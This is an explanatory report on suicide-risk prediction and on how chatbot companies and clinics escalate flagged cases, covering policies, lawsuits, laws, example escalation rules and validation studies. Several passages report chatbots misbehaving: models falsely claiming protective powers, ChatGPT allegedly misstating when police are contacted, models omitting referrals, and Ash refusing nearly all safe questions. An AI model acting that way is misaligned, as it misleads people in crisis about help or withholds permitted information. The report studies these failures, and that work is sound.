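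Numbers don't belong in the first minute of the call, though. The veterans on the psychiatric ward mostly advised clinicians to be sincere, to listen and to avoid overwhelming people with information. An opening along these lines would do that, once the caller has given their name and checked that the veteran can talk privately:

> "This isn't an emergency call, and you haven't done anything wrong. Every month VA uses a computer program to look through patients' records for people who might need more support. It's part of our work to prevent suicide, and this month the program picked out your record. It can't tell how you're feeling, and most people it picks out don't attempt suicide in the following month. I've read your chart, but I'd rather hear from you. Would you be willing to talk about how things are going? We can talk now or another day, or you can talk to someone you know better.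 If you'd rather not, that's fine, and your usual care won't change."

The caller shouldn't leave any of this on an answering machine, where a relative might hear it. If the veteran says yes, the caller should be able to offer an appointment that week, because one veteran in the survey pointed out that a call like this is frightening if no help follows.

Some veterans will immediately ask whether the caller is going to send the police or put them in hospital. The caller can truthfully say that the prediction alone won't lead to either. The caller can't promise that neither will happen, but can explain that if the veteran were in immediate danger, the caller would try to agree with them on what to do before calling anyone else.

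## When a chatbot detects the risk and no clinician is present

A VA clinician who calls a flagged veteran has their medical chart and phone number, and making the call is part of the clinician's job. When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, the company that runs it may have only an email address and the conversation. The conversation is a far better guide to how the person feels at that moment than two years of prescription records, but most of what a hospital would do next requires knowing who the person is and where they are.

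### What the company has to go on

In a chat, a scene from a novel, a question about a friend and a real goodbye can look alike, and someone in great danger may write nothing alarming. A chatbot can at least ask what the person means, which the software that scans school laptops can't do.

Finding a chatbot user is harder than finding a hospital patient. An internet address usually points to a city or region, not a house, and a user can hide even that. The name on the account may be invented. Unlike a hospital patient, the user also has no staff who were responsible for them before the crisis began, only an agreement to terms of service.

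ChatGPT also encounters far more people who may be at risk than any hospital does. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society pointed out that this was about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that it had more than a billion by September 2026. If the share has stayed the same, that is about 1.5 million people a week.

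OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people who show these signs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. If it flags 0.15% of users, the true share is only about 0.06%, and roughly two-thirds of the flags are wrong. If it still caught 90% and flagged 0.15% of users but made no wrong flags, the true share would be about 0.17%. OpenAI's figure is best read as somewhere around a million people a week. It counts people who wrote certain things, and nobody knows how many of them later attempted suicide.

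### From detection to a message to a relative

OpenAI has described its procedure in more detail than most companies. Its automated systems, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and reasoning models, scan conversations for signs of danger. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message may seem harmless on its own but form part of a worrying pattern across one long conversation or several. The company says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to notice such patterns.

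The first response is ChatGPT's own reply. OpenAI trains it to withhold information that would help someone harm themselves, to calm the situation, and to suggest a professional or someone the user trusts. Its replies also include a crisis line for the user's country and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). The switch requires no action from the user, and a false alarm does little more than slow the answer.

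Other people become involved only in some cases. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if the system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, available since May 2026. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them first. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a short message.

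According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, OpenAI sends the contact a message saying that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asking them to check in, but doesn't include a transcript. OpenAI aims to finish its reviews in under an hour. That is fast for a company with so many users, but a suicidal impulse may peak within minutes, so the user has to rely on the crisis line and ChatGPT's own reply in the meantime.

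It is good that this design tells the user first. A ChatGPT user who has named a contact gets a warning and a chance to speak to that person before the company does, whereas most patients in the civilian pilots of risk models never learned that a model had flagged them.

Whether OpenAI contacts the police depends on who is in danger. In 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Its April 2026 account mentions notifying police only about an imminent and credible risk to others. Teenagers are an exception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities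 if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. A 2025 OpenAI safety presentation also refers to sharing what "parents or emergency responders" need to protect a teenager.

### A million conversations

An invented example shows why a company might show a crisis line to everyone it flags but notify a relative only after human review. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, and in 1,000 of them the user is in a real crisis. Its detector flags 90% of the conversations with a user in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 900 conversations with a user in crisis and 9,990 of the other 999,000.

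Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real crises and dismiss 95% of the false alarms.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | n/a |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 810 | 500 | 62% |

A detector that is "99% specific" sounds nearly infallible, but about 11 of every 12 people it flags are not in crisis.

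By the threshold rule, responding to all 10,890 flags is worthwhile if the response does more than 11 times as much good for a person in crisis as it does harm to a person who isn't (9,990 ÷ 900 ≈ 11). Asking a gentle question easily meets this test. So does showing a crisis line, at least the first time, but a novelist who sees the same banner after every paragraph will learn to ignore it and may miss it on the day they need it. Switching to a more careful model also meets the test. Messaging a parent does not obviously meet it, and sending the police to 9,990 people who are not in crisis clearly fails it.

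After the review, a message to a contact the user chose is much easier to justify, because the benefit to a person in crisis needs to be only about 0.6 times the harm to someone who isn't. But the review also increases the number of people in crisis whom the system misses, from 100 to 190 out of 1,000.

Police visits remain hard to justify even at 62%, because a person in crisis may not be about to attempt suicide. If one in 20 of the people in crisis would attempt suicide in the following month, about 40 of the 1,310 confirmed cases would. Officers would visit more than 30 people for each one who would otherwise make an attempt within the month, and most of those attempts would not happen that night. The evidence on school alerts and forced evaluations in Allegheny County gives little reason to think the other visits would be harmless.

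Human review also takes a lot of staff time, about 900 hours for 10,890 conversations at five minutes each. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, the company would need more than 22,000 full-time reviewers. A "small team" can handle the work only if the system sends it a tiny fraction of these flags, either by setting a much higher threshold for review or by sending only flags for users who have someone to notify.

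Restricting notices to people who have signed up may also make the flags more accurate. If 1 in 100 of their conversations involved a crisis instead of 1 in 1,000, the same detector would have a PPV of 48% before human review. People who name a trusted contact are probably at higher risk than average, since many presumably do so because they have been in a crisis before, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a figure.

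### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

Anthropic's published approach involves fewer outsiders. In a December 2025 post, the company described a classifier that scans conversations on its Claude app for signs of suicide risk. When it detects them, the app shows a banner offering a helpline, a chat with a trained person, or other services in the user's country. These come from a directory run by ThroughLine, a company that checks crisis services worldwide. Anthropic requires users of the app to be adults, and the post doesn't mention notifying relatives or the police.

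Google's policy for its Gemini app prohibits instructions for suicide or self-harm. In April 2026, Google said it was simplifying the panel that Gemini shows when a conversation suggests a crisis, so that a user could call, text or chat with a crisis line in one step. The panel stays available for the rest of the conversation, which is sensible because a phone number shown 40 messages earlier is hard to find in a crisis.

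Meta has the longest experience with contacting outsiders about a user's suicide risk. Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk in 2017, and its reviewers could ask local emergency services to check on the person. The company reported more than 100 such checks in the first month. It did not use the system in the European Union. In August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots to stop discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert help instead. In February 2026, it announced alerts to parents whose teenagers repeatedly search Instagram for suicide or self-harm, and said it was building similar alerts for conversations with its AI.

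Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, added a pop-up in 2024 that directs users to a crisis line when they mention suicide or self-harm. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. If the company can tell which users are under 18, it no longer has to decide how to respond when a teenager is flagged in one of these chats. But the ban doesn't relieve the teenager's distress, and some of those users will have turned to another chatbot.

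These differences partly reflect what each product lets the company know about its users. A company with linked family accounts can notify a parent, but one that has only an email address can't. The differences also reflect a disagreement about whether a chatbot company should ever tell anyone about a user's risk. The companies' own descriptions don't show how well these systems work. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) reports that published tests have found serious gaps. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's version for teenagers an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

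### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave. These documents govern the chatbot's reply, which is the only response most users at risk will get.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the company's models to encourage or enable self-harm. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, the model should respond with empathy, make clear that it is an AI that can't act in the world, and encourage the user to seek support. It shouldn't assume the user is in immediate danger, but if they may be, it should urgently suggest emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI later required extra care with teenagers when they discuss self-harm or suicide, or ask for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret.

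The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is reorganized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

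One new passage is directly relevant to users at risk, although it doesn't mention suicide. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should instead consider how the person might feel after more thought, and help them reflect. This advice is hard to apply to someone in a suicidal crisis. Many people who survive one are later glad that somebody intervened, so a prediction of what they will later want is often a good reason to slow them down now. But under the passage, the model also shouldn't treat such a prediction as a decision the person has already made, which counts against taking control away from them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases like this.

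Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the business building a product on Claude has instructed. A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when discussing personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life.

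The constitution also tells Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders on its own initiative. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. The passage is about wrongdoing, not suicide, but the same reasons apply to a chatbot calling the police about a user it thinks is at risk, so it is safer to leave that decision to a person.

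### The suits over users' deaths

Families have helped advance these policies by suing. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had made him harmfully dependent on them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The companies agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

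Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, more directly concerns what a company should do with a flag. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without intervening (Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*). According to the complaint, 181 of these messages were flagged with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

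OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had bypassed its safety measures, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent.

If the figures are right, the detector worked. It flagged the same person repeatedly, which is much stronger evidence of risk than one flag on each of 377 people, but allegedly nothing followed from the flags except more of the chatbot's replies. A hundred suggestions to seek help are a poor defence if the user has plainly stopped responding to them, because by then the company has good evidence that they aren't working for him. OpenAI introduced parental controls, with notices about acute distress, a month after the suit.

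The Raines later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules in 2024 by telling the model to stay in a conversation about suicide instead of refusing to discuss it. People in the field disagree about whether that was a mistake. A chatbot that ends the conversation can leave a person feeling rejected during a crisis, while one that keeps talking may become a substitute for the people who could help. With its later use of a trusted contact, OpenAI tries to keep the conversation going while bringing in someone else.

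In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over deaths by suicide. One concerns Joshua Enneking, who was 26. According to his family's complaint, he asked ChatGPT when its reviewers would report a user to the police, and it replied that this was rare and usually required imminent plans with specifics. The complaint alleges that he then described such plans and nobody came. Enneking died in early August 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI said publicly that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. If that was already its practice when he asked, and the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT described OpenAI's procedure to him incorrectly, and he may have believed that someone was watching. A chatbot has to describe its company's policy on contacting outsiders correctly, whatever that policy is.

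Google faces a similar suit. In March 2026, the father of a Florida man who had died by suicide alleged that Gemini had fed his son's delusions. Google replied that Gemini had told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

### The police and Tumbler Ridge

The sharpest dispute about reporting a user to the police concerns violence against others. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

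The company and the people suing it agree on much of what happened. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered whether to refer it to the police. The reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account.

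The suits allege that OpenAI's own staff had judged the danger differently. A complaint filed for a badly injured 12-year-old alleges that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In September 2026 British Columbia's government also sued, alleging that the company's leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). There are now 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

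OpenAI has asked the US court to dismiss the suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police, and the company said it has strengthened its safeguards (OPB, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

OpenAI also changed its threshold. It no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account to the police today. That is easier to say about one account whose owner is known to have killed people than about everyone who writes similar things. O'Leary didn't say in the letter how many other accounts would meet the new criteria, or how many of their owners were ever dangerous. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the old threshold was too high or the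 new one is too low.

In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, privacy advocate Sharon Polsky questioned how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", and sociologist Mike Zajko warned that policies made in response to a horrific crime may not prevent similar ones. By contrast, Owen and Hayes (2026) argued in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that Canada should immediately bring chatbots under its planned online safety law.

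The case is a poor precedent for handling suicide risk. A possible attack on others can justify overriding a user's wishes when a danger to the user alone may not. Police are also trained to stop attackers, but their arrival can frighten or endanger a person in despair. Still, similar systems flag both risks, and a company that has been sued for failing to report a possible attack will be tempted to report suicide risk too.

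### What the law requires

Two US states require companies to have a procedure for users at risk. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and to publish it on their websites. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law covers chatbots that can meet a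 user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and excludes customer service bots. A court could read this definition to include or exclude a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. In 2025, Illinois instead prohibited companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional.

The New York and California laws both require a referral, which a company can provide by showing a phone number. Neither law requires it to tell a relative or the police. A referral is the response that the 8% PPV in the invented example supports. But a company could have done everything these laws require in a case like the one the Raines describe, where the user kept returning to the chatbot despite repeated referrals.

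*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that US and Canadian federal laws allow a company to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but don't require it. The US provision covers a danger of death or serious injury to "any person", which includes the user.

#### Do companies have a duty to protect?

Clinicians can have a legal duty to act on what patients tell them. The best-known source of this duty is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, a case about a man who killed a young woman after telling his therapist that he intended to. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the victim. Other states have adopted versions of the rule, some of which permit a warning but do not require one.

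In California, the same duty doesn't cover suicide, at least not in that form, though people often assume it does. In Bellah v. Greenspan (1978), a state appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents that she might take her own life. It held that confidentiality outweighed the benefit of a warning when only the patient was in danger. A psychiatrist still has to treat a suicidal patient competently, which may mean arranging closer care.

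Ten years later, in Nally v. Grace Community Church, the state's Supreme Court considered the duties of counsellors who weren't therapists. A young man had died by suicide after counselling from pastors at his church. The court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional, partly because they had no control over him and partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help.

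A chatbot company resembles the pastors more than the psychiatrist, because it has no licence, no treatment relationship and little control over the user. Unlike the pastors, though, it designed the product, profits from it and can read every word of the conversation. The suits over users' deaths mostly allege that the chatbot was a defective product or that the company designed it negligently, and neither claim depends on treating the company as a therapist. The Tumbler Ridge suits test more directly whether the clinicians' duty applies, because their central complaint is that OpenAI knew about a danger and did not warn anyone. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province is claiming both negligence and unsafe design. Until the courts rule, the clinicians' duty does not clearly extend to companies.

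A ruling against OpenAI could discourage companies from monitoring conversations for suicide risk. Under US negligence law, someone who starts to help must generally do so with reasonable care. If monitoring creates a duty to warn, a company could reduce its liability by monitoring less. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring detection, as New York does, and protecting companies from liability when they follow a reasonable published procedure, even if it fails.

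### Whether to contact somebody else

The main argument for contacting someone is that a friend can sit with a person, take them to hospital or make their home safer, which a chatbot can't do. People who disclose suicidal thoughts for the first time usually tell a relative, friend or partner, so a message to one of them brings in the kind of help that people most often choose. Sometimes it could save a life, as an alert may have done for the girl in Neosho. If a company knows that someone is about to die and doesn't tell their mother, she will not see privacy as a good enough reason.

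Most of the objections concern who gets the message. A teenager may be suicidal because of what happens at home, and an abusive parent can learn from a notice that the child has been talking. The notice can also expose a secret the child wrote about alongside the suicidal thoughts, such as being gay. OpenAI says parents get only the information they need to support their teenager's safety, which reduces this risk, but a parent who receives an alarming message will ask questions. A reviewer who reads the conversation may see that the danger is at home, and should be able to alert a crisis service or a child protection agency instead of the parents.

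A notification policy also affects everyone else who uses the chatbot. When OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it might refer some conversations to the police, users complained that they could no longer trust it, and Futurism noted that Altman had called for ChatGPT conversations to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. If people stop mentioning suicide to chatbots, the detector finds fewer of them, and they also miss the crisis line and the suggestion to call a friend. Nobody has measured how many would stop, but even a small share could outweigh the benefits. If a notification policy reached 810 people in crisis but led 5% of a million users to hide their distress, that 5% would include about 50 people in crisis whom the chatbot could no longer help.

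In that example, the policy is still worthwhile if a notice does even a tenth as much good as the help those 50 people lose. The answer changes if people in crisis are much more likely than others to hide what they feel, which is plausible because they have something to hide. If half of the 1,000 hid their feelings, the policy would reach 405 people, and 500 would lose that help.

Letting users choose the contact in advance meets most of these objections, because the user knows the rule, has picked someone safe, and can change their mind. But people with nobody to name can't use this option, and they may include some of those at greatest risk. Others will never set it up. A chatbot could suggest the option to users who have mentioned a past crisis, at a time when they are not in crisis, and could offer a crisis line's follow-up service to those who have no one to name.

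If an adult hasn't chosen a contact, the chatbot should by default keep talking and offer human help, and the company should not contact their relatives. The company should call emergency services only as a last resort, when the user says an attempt is under way or about to happen and can't or won't call for help, and the company has a reliable location for them. Where a medical or mental health crisis team is available, it should go instead of the police. Before anyone is contacted, the chatbot should ask the user directly whether they are safe now and tell them what will happen next.

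## Writing an escalation rule and testing it before use

A reviewer on a night shift can't apply the principle "call emergency services only as a last resort" until someone has written down what counts as a last resort. An escalation rule does this by setting out who does what, and how soon, when a system flags someone.

A complete rule covers the trigger and the evidence behind it, the responses allowed at each level of concern, who decides, the time limit, and what happens if nobody answers. It also covers what to tell the person, what the system may never do alone, what to log, and how a flag ends. The later items are easy to leave out. REACH VET, for instance, seems to have no step for telling veterans they have dropped off the list.

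### Two example rules

Both rules are invented. Their time limits and cut-offs are starting points that a clinic or company would have to adjust to its own staff and users.

| | Clinic with a records model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A score in the top 0.5% this month, from a model the clinic has checked on its own patients | What the user writes across the whole conversation. Level 1: an indirect sign. Level 2: suicidal thoughts. Level 3: intent, a plan or a date. Level 4: an attempt under way or about to happen |
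| Permitted responses | Chart review and a call. A safety plan or earlier appointment if the call shows a need. Emergency evaluation only because of what the patient says or does now | Level 1: ask directly. Level 2: keep talking, offer a crisis line, ask what makes it hard to use. Level 3: also urge emergency help, and message the user's trusted contact if there is one. Level 4: also call emergency services if the user can't or won't and the location is reliable |
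| Who decides | The patient's own clinician | The model, for its replies. A trained reviewer, for any contact with someone else |
| Time limit | Chart review within two working days, first call within three | Reply at once. Human review within 15 minutes at level 3 and immediately at level 4 |
| If nobody answers | Call on three different days, then send a message and call the emergency contact, if the patient has agreed to this. Never send the police because of silence alone | If the user stops replying, the reviewer decides from what the user has written. If the reviewer misses the time limit, a second one takes over |
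| What to tell the person | A program picked out their record, it can't tell how they feel, and they may decline the call | What the chatbot can and can't do and, before anyone contacts another person, who it will be and why |
| Never without a human decision | Contact relatives or police, reduce care, or put a warning in the chart | Contact anyone. The chatbot must also never claim that it has done so, or end a conversation because the user mentioned suicide |
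| What to log | Score, model version, each attempt to call, and the reason for any decision not to call | Level, the words that set it, model version, and the reviewer's decision |
| How the flag ends | The clinician closes it after contact or the last attempt, and tells the patient if the patient knew about it | The user gives a clear answer that fits the rest of the conversation. A change of subject doesn't end it |

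### An ambiguous case

Suppose Daniel, 52, left a psychiatric ward two months ago and has since missed two appointments. On Monday his risk score puts him on the clinic's list. His clinician reads the chart on Tuesday, calls on Wednesday, gets no answer, and leaves only a name and number. That night Daniel tells a chatbot that he has found somebody to take his dog because he "won't be around after Friday".

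Daniel may be planning suicide, or he may be moving. The sign is indirect, so the chatbot starts at level 1 and asks whether he is going away or thinking about suicide. He replies that it's mostly a job abroad and that he would rather talk about something else.

The chatbot's rule doesn't cover an answer like "mostly", and designers run cases like this before launch to find such gaps. A sensible addition would be to have the chatbot move up one level when an answer leaves both readings open, but only for responses that involve just the user. It would then explain why it asked, offer a crisis line, and ask something more specific, such as what the job is and who is taking Daniel to the airport. A detailed answer would lower the level. If he wrote instead that it didn't matter any more, the date he had mentioned would put him at level 3, and a reviewer would read the conversation within 15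 minutes.

Daniel doesn't answer the clinic's calls on Thursday or Friday either. People often ignore calls from numbers they don't know, so his silence doesn't justify sending the police. The clinician sends a message offering an appointment on Monday and calls Daniel's sister, whom he named as his emergency contact.

If Daniel is moving abroad, the two rules have put him through some awkward questions and a call to his sister. If he is in danger, the clinic may be too late, because its deadlines suit a score that covers a month, not a plan with a date. The company knew the date, the clinic knew about the ward and the missed appointments, and neither had the other's information.

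### Fixed rules and the model's judgment

A fixed rule ties a response to something that anyone can check, such as a phrase, a score or the user's age. It treats everyone alike, and after a bad outcome an investigator can tell whether the system followed it. But a rule based on words can miss their meaning. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested one model that, as its provider served it, returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalating agitation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

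More careful rules help, but people still disagree about how to apply them. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters judged 94 items against rules that clinicians had written for chatbots, and agreed about crisis resources on 80 of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model's own judgment handles indirect language better. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, who had set up a private code of colours and symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Ash's separate risk classifier did not flag later messages in this code, but the chatbot itself recognised their meaning and gave crisis resources.

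That judgment can also go badly wrong. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) found that models sometimes claim protective powers they don't have. In the first phase of the study, Llama did this in every session and never once referred the user to a hotline. Someone who believes that help is on its way has less reason to call for it, which is why the example rule forbids such claims. Models can overreact too. In a 2025 study of veterans' cases, GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran, however urgent the case, according to a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

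Models may also leave out a step because they rate the reply as better without it. Rein's team showed models their own replies, each of which had missed a criterion, alongside replies that met it. The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when the researchers supplied it, but without it they usually chose their own. When the missing step was a referral to specific help, 39% of the models' explanations explicitly justified leaving it out. Leaving a step out may sometimes have been right, since the study did not test which reply would help a person more. But a company that wants its chatbot to take a step every time has to write that step down.

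The most sensible division is for the model to interpret messages and word its replies, and for fixed rules to limit any action that involves another person. A separate detector can run alongside the model as a second check.

### Silent running

The easiest way to test a model that predicts risk from health records is to run it on live data without showing anyone the scores. This has to happen before staff start using the scores, because acting on them changes the outcomes the model is trying to predict. Vanderbilt ran a silent test of this kind from June 2019 to April 2020, scoring about 392 visits a day.

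The team expected the scores to be too high. About one in five people in the training data had attempted suicide (3,250 of 15,945), whereas in the silent run there was one recorded attempt for every 900 or so predictions (129 for 115,905). To measure the error, *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* uses Spiegelhalter's z:

z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)]

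Here p is the predicted probability for a visit, and y is 1 if the outcome followed and 0 if it did not. If the predictions are right, z is usually between −2 and 2. For rare outcomes, a large negative z means the model predicted too many. In the first five months z was −3.1, which would rarely happen by chance.

The team then recalibrated the model, which means adjusting the probabilities while keeping the ranking. The usual method is to fit two numbers, a and b, so that

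log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where q is the corrected probability. The team fitted its correction to the first five months and tested it on the next five, where z was 1.1, close enough to zero to be consistent with good calibration.

This success may not apply to suicide attempts. The −3.1 and 1.1 probably refer to suicidal thoughts. The paper doesn't specify the outcome, but over the whole study z was −1.4 for suicidal thoughts and −24.7 for attempts. That would help explain why the scores still seemed much too high when Vanderbilt later used them to predict attempts in its neurology clinics. By the paper's calibration figures for attempts (a = −5.49, b = 0.19), a score of 3% corresponded to a real risk of about 0.2%.

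Even the z of −1.4 can mislead, because it averages over errors in opposite directions. For suicidal thoughts, z was −10.6 in the adult hospital, where the model predicted too many cases, and +27.3 in the psychiatric settings, where it predicted too few. One correction for the whole medical centre can't fix both errors, so a hospital should check calibration separately in each setting where it plans to show the score.

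The silent run should also check results for each group of patients. In the highest-risk tier at Vanderbilt, staff would have had to screen 373 White patients to find one who went on to attempt suicide, but only 176 Black patients. This suggests that the same score meant about twice the risk for Black patients, although only 18 of them had recorded attempts. The study recorded 129 attempts by 85 people in total. A silent run should therefore last until it has recorded enough outcomes, however many scores it has produced. Vanderbilt also had no data on deaths by suicide or on attempts treated elsewhere.

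Moving a model to a new population can cause the same problem. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* tested a Swedish model on 16,130 people who had come to an English hospital after self-harm. The model ranked their risk fairly well, but only 56% as many people died by suicide as it had predicted. Recalibration brought the ratio to 100%, but that was guaranteed because the researchers fitted the correction to the same patients. Vanderbilt ran a better test by using data from earlier months to correct predictions for later ones. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* found that recalibration can make an existing model useful for people it was not built for.

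#### Checking a chatbot on real conversations

A company should test a safeguard without switching it off. It can run a new detector silently beside the old one, or check afterwards what its system missed. Stamatis and colleagues ran an after-the-fact check on 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash. A language model picked out 800 that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm, of which Ash's classifier had already flagged 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and found 80 real cases. Ash had given crisis resources anyway in 77 of these, and the other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

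*Beyond Simulations* reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations, but clinicians found no risk in 264 of those. Without them, the rate is at least 0.56%. The classifier alone caught at most 456 of the remaining 536 cases, or 85%, so the second layer was important. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Clinicians also read only conversations that the language model had picked out, so they could not find cases that both systems had missed.

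### Comparing chatbots with clinicians' ratings

In 2025, Ryan McBain of RAND and his colleagues tested whether chatbots become more cautious as questions become more dangerous. Three psychiatrists and ten psychologists rated 30 questions about suicide from very low to very high risk, according to how harmful a direct answer could be. The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and collected 9,000 responses in total.

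Elbarbary and colleagues report that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini matched the clinicians at the extremes. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three answered the very-high-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* notes that a chatbot might have refused because of a single keyword, and that another panel of experts might have rated the questions differently.

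Two later studies reused the questions. Stamatis and colleagues put them to three versions of GPT-5 and to Ash:

| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers, GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Direct answers, Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89–93% | 27% |
| Medium | 62–69% | 18% |
| High | 34–79% | 0% |
| Very high | 0–14% | 0% |

The GPT-5 models became more cautious as the risk rose, though by different amounts. Ash avoided every high-risk question, but it also declined to answer 95% of the questions clinicians considered safest. The researchers count its caution as a strength, but a person who asks for basic facts about suicide and gets no direct answer may not ask again.

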